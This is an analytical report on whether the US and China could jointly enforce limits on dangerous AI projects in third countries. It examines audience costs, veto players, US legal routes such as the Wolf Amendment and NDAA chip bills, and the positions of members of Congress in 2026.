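| Only two elections matter | 0.64 | 0.60 | Join |
| Risk falls to 10%, then 5%, after the first election | 0.68 | 0.60 | Join |
| The danger looks worse, so B = 15 | 0.51 | 0.50 | Join, barely |
| The partner's exit does less harm, so L = 5 | 0.51 | 0.33 | Join |

The calculation also assumes that a deal abandoned after eleven years was worth nothing while it lasted. If the benefit instead arrives in four equal parts, one in each presidential term, the loss of 2.2 becomes a gain of 0.06, or almost break-even. Spreading the benefit this way suits a pact against terrorists, where each year without an attack is a gain in itself. It suits MIRI's aim less well, because a superintelligence project that resumes after the pact collapses has only been delayed. The delay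 might still be useful if researchers made progress on safety in the meantime.

Washington would have to make the same estimate about Beijing, where the risk comes from succession rather than elections. *China in Xi's "New Era"*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, recounts that Xi promoted no successor at the 2017 Party congress and that the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency the next year. The Jamestown Foundation's *Terminal Authority* treats the succession as an emerging crisis. An American planner might reasonably think China very likely to stay in the deal while Xi rules, but have no idea how likely that is afterwards.

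### Audience costs, and whether Xi faces any

Leaders can try to make a promise more believable by exposing themselves to a penalty for breaking it. The idea comes from Fearon (1994). *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* models a crisis as a war of attrition in which a leader can attack, back down or escalate at each moment. A leader who backs down suffers a domestic political penalty, called an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on. Leaders who do not intend to fight would rather not increase that penalty, so a rival can infer that a leader who keeps escalating is probably serious. Scholars following Fearon generally expected democracies to send this signal better, because elected leaders cannot control whether voters will punish a retreat.

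Audience costs can help or hurt a partnership between rivals. A president who publicly staked their reputation on the pact would find it harder to leave, which raises p in the calculation above. But a politician who has promised for years to be tough on Beijing incurs an audience cost for softening, and may never sign. Secrecy avoids that cost but also removes the public commitment that would have reassured the partner. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) estimates these costs in a model of repeated disputes and connects them with the problem of reversal. A government will accept a large penalty for backing down today only if it expects the resulting peace to last.

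Whether Chinese leaders face audience costs is disputed. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argued that many dictators do, because colleagues can remove them. She set out what this requires:

- People with power must be able to coordinate against the leader. It is dangerous to move alone, so they need to talk without the leader's police finding out, and they need to expect to keep their own jobs afterwards.
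- They must think worse of a leader who threatens and retreats than of one who never threatened.
- Foreigners must be able to see that the leader could fall.

The Soviet Union after Stalin met these conditions. The plotters who removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 first secured the cooperation of the KGB, which he did not personally control, and nearly all top officials kept their posts afterwards. Saddam Hussein's Iraq did not meet them, because he ran the security services himself and filled high offices with relatives. In Weeks's statistical tests on military disputes, democracies had no significant advantage over most autocracies in signalling resolve. They did have an advantage over some, including "personalist" regimes, where one person controls appointments and the police, and regimes too new for outsiders to read.

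In 2008, Weeks would have classified China as a single-party state, whose leaders should face audience costs. The *Journal of Democracy* article and the Jamestown Foundation both describe a return to personalist rule under Xi. If they are right, Xi is freer than his predecessors to sign an unpopular deal, but his signature is also a weaker guarantee. Whether China is now personalist is a matter of judgement, because the Party still has its own apparatus and millions of members, unlike Saddam's circle of relatives, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether senior officials could still act together.

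Critics doubt the audience-cost mechanism itself. Scholars who searched the crises since 1945 found hardly any clear cases. Leaders mostly avoided threats that would trap them, and the public cared more about whether a policy was right than about whether it matched an earlier statement. Others think that audience costs depend on a free press, which would rule China out whatever its elite can do. Defenders reply, as Weeks notes, that leaders avoid situations in which they would incur these costs, so the historical record will contain few examples even if the fear of them is common. Experiments partly avoid this problem because researchers can set the situation themselves. The evidence concerns military threats, however, and a promise to share intelligence on a rogue data centre may provoke a different reaction.

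### Veto players

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, presents a theory related to win-sets that focuses on veto players, the people or bodies whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows, as their views move further apart, and as the members of each body become more united. The president, the House and the Senate are the three veto players in American legislation, though Congress can override the president's veto.

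In this theory, many veto players make existing policy hard to change, whether or not that policy involves cooperation. Before a deal exists, they make it harder to pass any law the deal would need. Once Congress has written a partnership into law, they make it harder to repeal, because an opponent must persuade all of them. A president who uses existing powers instead avoids the difficulty of passing a law but loses this protection. A successor can then cancel the arrangement alone, as Trump cancelled Biden's order on safe AI. Working through Congress is therefore slower and less likely to succeed, but it lowers the risk of reversal.

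China looks simple by comparison. If the Standing Committee or Xi is the only veto player, Beijing can join or leave a deal quickly, so its promises are easy to obtain but hard to rely on. This is close to what Weeks's analysis implies about a personalist leader. But a count of veto players leaves out the officials, such as those in the security services, who carry out a decision and can quietly weaken it.

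### Why a hawk may find it easier

Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, went to Beijing in 1972. Scholars usually explain this by the gap between what leaders and voters know. Leaders have intelligence reports and expert advice, while voters must guess whether an opening to a rival is wise. Voters have more reason to trust a hawk who proposes one, because a hawk dislikes cooperation and would propose it only if the case were strong, whereas a dove would propose it in almost any circumstances.

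An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose voters think there is a 50 percent chance that conditions favour cooperation with China. A dove always proposes cooperation when conditions are good and 80 percent of the time when they are bad. A hawk proposes it half the time when conditions are good and 5 percent of the time when they are bad. Voters should then put the chance that conditions are good at 56 percent after a dove's proposal (0.5/(0.5 + 0.4)) and 91 percent after a hawk's (0.25/(0.25 + 0.025)).

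Schultz (2005), in *The Politics of Risking Peace*, adds an electoral reason why hawks can reach out to an adversary more easily than doves. He modelled two distrustful states trying to find out over two periods whether they can cooperate. A hawkish party that reaches out moves towards the centre, where the undecided voters are. A dovish party that does the same confirms the suspicion that it is soft, and may feel pressure to look tough instead.

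The theory was developed to explain elected leaders, so it may not hold in Beijing. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that the hawk's advantage reverses in autocracies. A dictator does not need to convince voters, and the officials who could remove him usually know as much about foreign affairs as he does, so they don't need his hawkish reputation to judge a deal. Cooperation depends more on whether the dictator wants it, and a dove wants it more. The most promising pair is therefore a democratic hawk and an autocratic dove. Goldfien tests this on Ronald Reagan with Mikhail Gorbachev, and on Israel's Menachem Begin with Egypt's Anwar Sadat. Several of Sadat's foreign ministers resigned during the peace process, but he continued it. His police broke up student protests against his trip to Jerusalem.

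Both pairs succeeded, and Goldfien leaves it to later work to count how often such pairs fail. What happened to the two autocrats also suggests that they faced constraints at home. Islamist soldiers assassinated Sadat in 1981, partly over the peace with Israel, and Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in 1991. The Egyptian treaty has nonetheless lasted more than four decades, so an autocrat's deal can outlive him, at least when his successor also benefits.

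The theory gives mixed results when applied to 2026. Trump built a reputation for toughness on Chinese trade, which ought to help. But a hawk persuades voters by seeming reluctant, and Trump does not seem reluctant when he says there will never be a problem while he and Xi are in charge. Goldfien also suggests that a dovish leader in Beijing could matter as much as a hawkish one in the West, but Xi is not an obvious dove, since his Party presents itself as standing up to foreign powers.

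### What is different about policing others

These theories mostly concern deals in which two countries change their own behaviour and can count what they receive in return. The benefit of joint enforcement is much harder for voters to measure because it is a disaster that does not happen, while export losses, broken ties with friendly countries and perhaps civilian deaths are visible. Successful enforcement can also weaken its own support, and so may shrink what Putnam calls the win-set, because each year without an AI catastrophe makes the danger look smaller and a failure of the deal look less serious.

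Enforcement also depends on secret evidence. A president who asks the public to accept a joint operation against a foreign laboratory usually cannot publish that evidence, so people have to judge by the president's reputation. That should make a hawk's advantage unusually large with the public, but much smaller with members of the congressional intelligence committees, who see some of the evidence themselves. Those members may object less to the target than to showing the Chinese how American agencies found it. A leak could end the operation, as publicity ended the arms-for-hostages plan.

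The country targeted for enforcement may also have allies in the United States or China. Putnam describes Japanese officials visiting Capitol Hill and British diplomats courting Irish-American leaders to loosen the domestic limits on an American negotiator. A government facing enforcement could use the same kinds of contacts to tighten those limits. If the targeted AI project were in Britain or Israel, members of Congress would defend the host country, and if it were in Russia or Pakistan, parts of the Chinese state probably would. This opposition may emerge only with the first real case, because the agreement would be signed before any target was named. Each act of enforcement would then in effect need its own ratification, possibly against different opponents, so a partnership could win its first vote and still never act against a country with influential allies.

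### How much the theories can explain

One objection to win-sets is that observers learn their limits only when a deal fails. If every failure counts as proof that the win-sets did not overlap, the theory cannot be disproved or used to forecast. Putnam concedes part of this. He reports that the negotiators at Bonn usually misjudged each other's politics, and he says any testable version needs a separate theory of who holds power at home and what they want.

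Putnam's defenders can point to domestic limits that are visible beforehand. A US treaty needs 67 senators, and statutes, recorded votes and official doctrine show some of the other limits. The theory also implies that a foreign government should aim its concessions at the undecided in the other country, whereas it would offer whatever that country valued most if only national interest mattered. Putnam proposed checking trade negotiations for this pattern. The theory is harder to test on China because so many of the country's internal limits are unpublished.

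Another objection is that leaders can change opinion at home. They can persuade, pay off opponents, reframe a deal, or use a foreign demand to strengthen their own side, as Schmidt did. On this view a fixed win-set is a poor guide, and a willing president could create the support that a partnership needs. This is partly right, especially since most voters have not formed firm views on policing foreign AI projects. But Wilson toured the country in 1919 to win support for his treaty and failed. Putnam also expects foreign pressure to backfire more often when it comes from an adversary, so Xi's endorsement could lose an American president votes. Xi has more influence over opinion at home because he controls the Chinese press, though his officials know how that press works and may be harder to persuade.

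## Laws and bills: what Congress can forbid, fund or undo

No American statute forbids a president from agreeing with Xi on joint action against dangerous AI projects elsewhere. But the law determines how many others must consent, which agencies may do the work, and what Washington can offer Beijing in return.

### Four routes to an agreement

A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which is slow to win even when the subject and the partner are familiar. Barack Obama signed New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, in April 2010. The Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26 that December, after he promised heavy spending on the American arsenal. A treaty on joint enforcement would fail if 34 senators did not want to be seen trusting Beijing, even if it were popular in the House.

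A treaty is also easier to undo than the difficult Senate vote suggests. Presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate, as Carter did with the defence treaty with Taiwan and Trump with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and no court has stopped them. Congress can also cancel a treaty's effect inside the US by passing an ordinary law that contradicts it. In 2023 Congress prohibited presidents from leaving NATO without either a two-thirds vote in the Senate or an act of Congress. A similar law might protect an AI pact better than the treaty vote would, but no court has decided whether the NATO law binds a president.

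A president can instead ask both chambers to approve an agreement as an ordinary law. Congress approved the interim agreement that froze American and Soviet missile launchers this way in 1972, and the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993. Approval takes simple majorities, though 41 senators can usually hold up a bill by refusing to end debate. This route suits joint enforcement better than a treaty because a single law can approve the agreement, fund inspectors and give agencies powers they lack, for instance over rented computing. A later president could still stop cooperating with Beijing, but the powers and duties would remain law until Congress repealed them.

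Presidents make more than 90% of the country's international agreements without either kind of vote, relying on their own constitutional powers or on an earlier statute or treaty. These executive agreements can take effect within days, but they cannot override a statute, and the next president can usually end them. Under a 1961 arms control law, only a treaty or new legislation can oblige the US to reduce its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. That law probably would not cover a pact that only policed outsiders, but it might cover MIRI's draft, which would also cap the Pentagon's own AI training.

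The quickest route is a statement that isn't legally binding, such as the promise on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made in Lima. The September 2026 lists of results appear to be nonbinding too. A government can abandon such a statement by not following up on it. Congress has occasionally demanded a say in nonbinding agreements, as in 2015, when it gave itself time to review the nuclear deal with Iran.

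State Department lawyers choose between these routes based on factors such as how far the commitment affects the whole nation, whether it needs new laws and which route Congress prefers. A president who expects to lose a vote in Congress has an incentive to conclude that the agreement can proceed without congressional approval.

### What the president must tell Congress

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the executive to send Congress the text of every international agreement other than a treaty. A defence law tightened the rules at the end of 2022. The State Department must now send congressional leaders and the foreign affairs committees a monthly list of new agreements, with the text and legal authority for each, and must publish most of the agreements within 120 days. The list must also include non-binding documents that could significantly affect foreign policy, or that a committee's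 chair or senior opposition member has requested in writing. The incident channel seems to fit the first description, so congressional leaders should have received a text if officials wrote one.

Non-binding arrangements that the armed forces and intelligence agencies make under their own authority do not have to appear on the State Department's list. US and Chinese intelligence agencies could therefore share information about a suspicious data centre under an unlisted arrangement. Other laws entitle the congressional intelligence committees to be told about it, but those committees include only a few dozen of Congress's 535 members.

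### The Wolf Amendment

Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican and persistent critic of China's human rights record, chaired the House subcommittee that writes NASA's budget. In April 2011 he added a rider to the law that funded the government for the rest of the fiscal year. It barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from using their funds to "develop, design, plan, promulgate, implement, or execute" any bilateral policy, programme, order or contract to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" or with a Chinese-owned company. An activity was exempt only if a later law specifically authorised it.

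The science office violated the rider three weeks later. Armstrong (2011), in *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, described the case to a House subcommittee on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The office's director, John Holdren, met China's science minister between 6 and 10 May to discuss procurement and intellectual property. He also spoke at a larger dialogue run by the State Department and the Treasury, and his office hosted a dinner for the Chinese guests. The office reported a total cost of $3,500, including the time of nine employees.

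GAO's lawyers read the rider literally and concluded that the office had violated both it and the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money Congress has not made available. The office did not deny doing what the rider prohibited, but argued that the prohibition was unconstitutional. GAO refused to judge that argument, saying it was a matter for the courts, and knew of no court that had considered the rider.

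Justice Department lawyers had reached the opposite conclusion three weeks before GAO reached its own. The department's *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of OSTP with China* (2011) starts from the president's exclusive power to conduct diplomacy. On that view, Congress cannot decide whom the president sends to talk to a foreign government, when they talk or what they discuss, and it cannot get the same result by withholding money from an office it otherwise funds. The department extended this protection to preparation, travel, translation, meals and small gifts.

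The department also conceded that Congress may forbid officials to carry out agreements the president has already made, as long as the work is not itself diplomacy. For example, Congress could refuse to pay for a conference where American businesses worked out how to meet energy-efficiency targets, even if the targets came from a deal with China. But it could not refuse to pay officials to assess whether that deal was working if they needed the answer for the next round of talks.

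At the hearing that November, Holdren relied on the Justice Department's advice, The Washington Times (2011) reported. His spokesman had said that the department's opinions take precedence over GAO's, according to NASA Watch. Wolf asked the Attorney General to hold Holdren "to full account" (Congressional Record, 2011). The Antideficiency Act carries criminal penalties, although nobody is known to have been convicted under it. Officials invited to AI talks under a similar rider would have the department's legal protection but might still face a public finding that they broke the law, so some would probably stay away.

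Wolf left Congress in January 2015, but his rider has survived. The fiscal 2026 version, in the Congressional Record (2026), has an exception that the original lacked. NASA or the science office may go ahead with an activity if, after consulting the FBI, it certifies that the activity carries no risk of passing China information with national or economic security implications. It must also certify that the activity will not knowingly involve officials whom the US has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. The certification must reach Congress's spending committees 30 days in advance. NASA has still had small exchanges with China, such as trading orbital data in 2021 to keep the two countries' Mars spacecraft from colliding.

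Trump signed the latest version into law on 23 January 2026 (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026). The House had passed the package 397–28 and the Senate 82–15 (Federal Budget IQ, *FY26 Appropriations*). Those votes were on three large spending bills at once, so they show how easily a rider survives once it is in the text but are weak evidence of how many members support it. The next year's bill was still a Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) draft in mid-November, but temporary spending laws normally carry the old conditions forward.

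### The same rider, aimed at AI enforcement

If a legislator applied Wolf's wording to AI, its reach would depend on which spending bill it went into. The bill Wolf used also funds the officials who license chip exports, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, and the FBI. Other bills fund the State Department, the armed forces and the Treasury, which leads the SI Dialogue. The legislator could cover all these agencies by restricting money in "this or any other Act", a phrase the fiscal 2026 law already uses to keep certain Guantánamo detainees out of the US.

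A rider of that kind would affect some forms of joint enforcement much more than others:

- A telephone call about a dangerous project would be a violation on GAO's reading and protected diplomacy on the Justice Department's. If the president wanted the call to happen, it probably would.
- A permanent team comparing model tests, a shared list of suspect chip buyers, and inspectors in data centres are all ways of carrying out an agreement. GAO would apply the ban, and the Justice Department's own reasoning would let Congress impose it on most of this work.
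- For sabotage or bombing, a president would claim powers as commander-in-chief, which the 2011 opinion does not address. It does note that presidents have treated asking a foreign government to carry out covert action as diplomacy. On that view, a president could ask Beijing to sabotage a laboratory even if Congress had forbidden American agencies to help.

The 2011 fight was over the cheapest part of cooperation, while the expensive part depends on money that both offices agree Congress can control. The present exception would be of little use because a training run can finish in less than 30 days and any warning worth sending would have national security implications. The human rights condition could also exclude some of the Chinese security officials with the most useful information.

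The Wolf Amendment covers only bilateral activities. The Justice Department read it as applying only to arrangements that are both two-sided and cooperative, so the science office could keep helping to screen Chinese investments. A rider that copied this wording might not cover a partnership that also included Britain or Singapore. Congress could easily close this gap. Another clause in the fiscal 2026 law forbids spending to implement the Arms Trade Treaty, which is multilateral, until the Senate approves it. Congress has kept that clause even though Trump announced in 2019 that the US would not join the treaty.

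A president could veto a standalone bill banning cooperation, and 34 senators could sustain the veto. But vetoing a spending bill over one clause risks the budgets of whole departments, and presidents of both parties have signed Wolf's rider year after year.

### Limits on soldiers and scientists

In 1999, after a House committee under Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American nuclear weapon designs, Congress restricted contacts with the Chinese military in the defence law for fiscal 2000. The Secretary of Defense may not authorise an exchange that would create a national security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to any of twelve areas, including force projection, nuclear operations, surveillance and reconnaissance, military space operations and the release of classified information. Search-and-rescue and humanitarian work are exempt.

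American and Chinese officers planning a strike on a data centre would have to discuss several of the listed areas. The law gives the Secretary some discretion over what exposure is inappropriate. The Pentagon invited China's navy to the RIMPAC exercise in the Pacific in 2014 and 2016, and Congress responded in the 2018 defence law by barring China from RIMPAC until its conduct in the South China Sea met certain conditions. The fiscal 2000 limits apply to the Defense Department, so they would not stop diplomats from passing on a warning.

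The US–China science agreement shows that cooperation can survive congressional opposition in a reduced form. The two governments signed it in January 1979 as a five-year executive agreement and kept extending it. It made the White House science office responsible for coordination on the American side, and Wolf's rider restricted that office in 2011.

The 2018 extension of the US–China science and technology agreement expired in August 2023. That June, Representative Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on competition with China, and nine other Republicans had asked the State Department not to renew the agreement, arguing that joint research had helped China's military. Other members drafted a bill requiring notice to Congress before any renewal. The Biden administration agreed to two six-month extensions, let the agreement lapse in August 2024 and signed a new five-year version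 on 13 December. Gallagher's successor, John Moolenaar, had urged it to leave the decision to the next administration.

The new version covers only basic research between government bodies and leaves out critical and emerging technologies, including AI. As an executive agreement, it did not need Congress's approval, so opponents could not block it, though they may have helped to narrow it. The administration had its own concerns about the safety of American researchers and Chinese restrictions on data, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to Congress.

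### Bills on AI and chips, 2025–26

Members of Congress have introduced many measures on Chinese access to American AI. The five in the table are the most directly relevant to an enforcement partnership.

| Measure | Leading sponsors | Main effect | Furthest point by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act | Josh Hawley | Bans AI trade, joint research and investment | Introduced January 2025, no vote |
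| Remote Access Security Act | Mike Lawler | Extends export controls to chips that foreigners rent online | Passed the House 369–22, January 2026 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Brian Mast (House), Jim Banks (Senate) | Bans sales of the most advanced chips; the House version lets Congress review other licences | House committee 42–2, January 2026; agreed for the NDAA |
| Chip Security Act | Tom Cotton (Senate), Bill Huizenga (House) | Requires advanced chips to have location tracking | House committee 42–0, March 2026; agreed for the NDAA |
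| Chip-tool bill | Pete Ricketts, with Chuck Schumer, Jim Risch and Andy Kim | Presses allies to match US controls on chipmaking machines | Agreed for the NDAA |

Hawley's bill comes closest to forbidding cooperation outright. Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it days after DeepSeek's cheap R1 model alarmed American investors. It would end trade in AI technology with China and forbid Americans to do AI research there or with Chinese entities of concern. Illegal trade could bring up to 20 years in prison. Read literally, the bill might apply to an American specialist who developed a safety test with a Chinese state laboratory, even under an agreement signed by the president. It had no co-sponsor and never reached a vote, which suggests that few senators wanted a complete break.

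The Chip Security Act had far more support. According to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), Cotton's version would require tracking mechanisms on advanced chips and make exporters report any that buyers had diverted or tampered with. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42–0. That vote was about keeping chips from China, so it does not show that the 42 members would oppose working with Beijing against a third party. The tracking could help joint enforcement, because a government that knew where its chips were could more easily find an undeclared cluster in a third country.

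Ricketts's bill would direct the Commerce and State departments to persuade allies that make chipmaking equipment to keep it from chipmakers in adversarial countries. If an ally refused, Washington would apply its own controls to that ally's companies. This would tighten the hardware controls that MIRI's plan depends on. But it would also pressure the Dutch government, which has objected on behalf of ASML. Any effort to deny equipment to third parties would need Dutch cooperation.

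The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress vote to block chip sales. Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it after Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. His version would send licences to his committee and the Senate Banking Committee, giving Congress 30 days to pass a resolution blocking them. Congress uses the same procedure for arms sales. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, such a resolution has to go to the president, who can veto it, and overriding the veto would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. In 2019 it passed resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them. For chips, the review would mostly bring delay and publicity, which could still deter a president from issuing a licence.

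The outright ban in the same bill could do more to prevent a partnership, because a president needs discretion over licences to offer Beijing sales in exchange for help against third parties. None of the three chip measures agreed for the NDAA is mainly about joint enforcement, but together they would make such a trade harder to offer.

### The fiscal 2027 defence bill in December 2026

These measures could become law through the fiscal 2027 NDAA, but the bill has been unusually hard to pass. The House approved it by only 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats voted against it in protest at the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version for the same reason the week before. By then Banks had secured a place for his AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate text (WBIW, 2026, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act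 in Senate NDAA*). Senate leaders later agreed to add Cotton's and Ricketts's bills. As of September, the whole NDAA was stalled until after the midterm elections.

The chip measures began to move again on 3 December, when Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them for the first time, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills in the defense bill. The package would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, or until at least June 2028 if it became law in December 2026. On 5 December, leaders still expected to release the text within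 days, so it was unclear whether it would let Congress review individual licences.

Neither chamber had yet passed the final version. Negotiators can still drop provisions from the package. In October 2025 the Senate passed its own defence bill by 77 votes to 20. It included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, but negotiators dropped the act from the final law two months later. If the 2026 bill does not become law before the new Congress meets on 3 January, the sponsors will have to start again. They would still have the support of Schumer and other leading Democrats, who also want the chip restrictions.

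### Each enforcement act under American law

Congress can most effectively oppose acts that need money, staff or time. It ended covert operations in Angola in 1976 and Nicaragua in 1984 by refusing to fund them, although Reagan White House officials then secretly found other money for the Nicaraguan rebels. The 1977 law behind most sanctions does not let presidents restrict the exchange of information and informational materials, and the developer of an open-weight model could argue that the model counts as such material.

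| Act against a third-party project | What a president could do alone | What Congress could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing warnings | Send them through any chosen official, as diplomacy | The technical staff and follow-up work; probably not the message itself |
| Denying chips and cloud computing | Refuse export licences; power over rented chips is disputed | Shared work on suspect buyers, and chip sales to China offered in return |
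| Pressing host governments | All of it | Very little, apart from money for later joint projects |
| Sanctions | Impose them after declaring a national emergency | The sanctions themselves, by a law passed over a veto if necessary |
| Sharing intelligence on targets | Decide which secrets to release, while keeping the intelligence committees informed | Money for the exchange; the fiscal 2000 law already limits the Pentagon |
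| Covert sabotage | Approve it in writing and notify the intelligence committees | Money for the operation |
| Military force | Begin a strike, report it within 48 hours, and continue for 60 days under the War Powers Resolution of 1973 | A longer campaign, by refusing authorisation or money, and detailed planning with Chinese officers |

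## Letters, hearings and elections: how far the hawkish consensus reaches

Congress could withhold money and staff from a partnership with Beijing, so its prospects depend heavily on how many members would want to. There is a bipartisan hawkish consensus on China, as writers on American politics often note, but the votes and speeches behind it mostly concern what Americans sell to China. Far fewer concern whether to talk to Beijing, and hardly any concern acting jointly with it.

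### How the hard line formed

For decades, presidents of both parties favoured engagement, the policy of drawing China into trade and diplomacy in the hope that it would become more open or at least more cooperative. The first Trump administration's December 2017 National Security Strategy said this premise had mostly proved false. Biden kept most of Trump's tariffs and added the controls on AI chips in October 2022, so by then presidents of both parties had taken a hard line on China.

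Recorded votes give a rough measure of the change. The table shows House votes, with the members in favour first.

| Measure | Year | House vote |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent normal trade relations with China | 2000 | 237–197 |
| Sanctions over Hong Kong's freedoms | 2019 | 417–1 |
| Ban on goods made with Uyghur forced labour | 2021 | 428–1 |
| Subsidies for American chip factories (CHIPS and Science Act) | 2022 | 243–187 |
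| Creation of a select committee on competition with China | 2023 | 365–65 |
| Forced sale or ban of TikTok | 2024 | 352–65 |

Almost no members of Congress oppose measures that punish Beijing for repression. More object when Americans have to pay, as with the chip subsidies, or when they see a risk at home. All 65 opponents of the select committee were Democrats, some of whom feared it would feed hostility towards Asian Americans.

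The lopsided votes also make the agreement look stronger than it is. Party leaders decide which bills reach the floor and have good reason to schedule China bills that will pass easily. A member who votes against forced labour in Xinjiang gives up very little. None of these votes was on whether the United States should work with China against a danger from elsewhere.

Some specialists think the consensus is shallower than it looks. Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argued in 2024 that the apparent agreement in Washington hid an unsettled debate about the purpose of competing with China. Even hawks disagreed about it. Biden's officials spoke of managing the competition, while Mike Gallagher, by then leaving the House, and Matt Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser, wrote that America should aim to win it. Joint enforcement could fit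 into a managed competition but is much harder to fit into a plan for victory over the Chinese Communist Party.

### Two letters from Democrats

In September 2026, the most explicit congressional support for working with Beijing came from Democrats. On 18 September Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and 28 colleagues wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Bessent, asking for shared standards and red lines, a standing crisis channel and contact between the two countries' AI researchers. They also asked the administration to address the "proliferation of advanced AI capability to third parties" (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026).

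That request comes closer to joint enforcement than anything else members of Congress signed that month. The signers argued that a model trained in one part of the world could do harm in another, and that the talks should deal with "the dangers that neither country can manage alone". But "address" is vague, and could mean sharing a list of suspicious chip buyers, having two officials compare notes twice a year, or putting pressure on a host government.

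The 29 signers were about one in seven House Democrats. They ranged from Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, to Jim Costa, a moderate from California's farm country. The other members were not necessarily opponents, because many never get round to signing a letter. A signature is also weak evidence that a member would defend an actual agreement with Beijing against attack.

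Seventeen Democratic senators, a little over a third of their caucus, wrote to Trump on 23 September. They wanted a formal agreement with China on developing, testing and using the most advanced models, and they wanted the talks to cover "technological verification of any agreed upon terms" (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*). They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reported that the group, led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, cited US–Soviet arms control as proof that rivals can check each other's compliance.

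A pause is a bolder request than anything in the House letter, but it has less to do with third parties. The senators wanted the United States and China to restrain themselves and to have that restraint verified. They expected other countries to follow because the two powers' rules would become the standard, and they did not propose forcing them to.

Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, went further than most of his party. IANS's *US lawmakers urge Trump to press China on detained Americans, AI chips* (2026) reported that he called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards" and announced an online hearing on it for the day before the summit. The scheduled witnesses included Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI researcher, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general. Khanna also wrote to the Chinese companies Moonshot AI,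 Alibaba and DeepSeek, asking them to commit to a binding agreement with American laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic had not agreed to testify despite repeated requests.

None of this had an obvious effect. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Bessent proposed the incident channel two days after the House letter asked for one, but officials normally prepare such proposals well in advance, so the letter probably did not prompt it. The letter did show him that such a deal had defenders in the other party.

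### The same week's attack from the other side

The Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, held a news conference with Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim on the day the senators' letter went out. Roll Call quoted Schumer calling Trump "the very first president who has negotiated away our export controls". Warren objected to any role for Nvidia's Jensen Huang in the negotiations and said that Congress should set export policy by law.

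Warren had also signed Van Hollen's letter, so on the same day she asked Trump to seek a formal AI agreement with Xi and attacked him for giving Xi too many chips. These positions are compatible, because a senator can want China to have weaker hardware and still want both governments to promise not to release a dangerous model. American presidents likewise kept military technology from Moscow while negotiating over missiles. Schumer made a similar argument about domestic rules, saying that limits on technology transfer could coexist with safeguards against AI risks.

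The positions do conflict in bargaining. Beijing wants chips more than almost anything else Washington could offer in an AI deal, and Schumer called the chip issue "non-negotiable" the week before. A president who satisfied both of Warren's demands would have to offer something other than chips in return for Chinese inspections or a Chinese pause.

Some of the criticism is partisan. According to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026), Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, accused Trump of "giving away the store". Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, praised the two presidents for working constructively and called the relationship "too big to fail". Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, complained that Republicans had blocked his bipartisan resolution against China's harassment of its critics abroad while Xi was in the country. In 2023, Republicans attacked a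 Democratic administration for renewing a science agreement with China. Members of Congress seem to become more hawkish when the other party holds the White House, which would make any president's deal with Beijing a target whatever its content.

Human rights concerns give members of both parties a more stable reason for distrust. Ten senators, including Republicans Ted Cruz, Tim Scott and James Lankford, asked Trump to press Xi to release detained pastors and members of religious minorities. Other members introduced resolutions on two American scholars in Chinese custody. One, the seismologist Youlin Chen, had worked with Chinese academics and, according to the resolution, was detained for 434 days before Chinese authorities allowed him a lawyer. The sponsors want the State Department to advise Americans to reconsider travel to China. Joint technical work on AI would require American specialists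 to go there, so this dispute could hamper cooperation even if nobody in Congress objected to its purpose.

### Republicans on AI risk and on China

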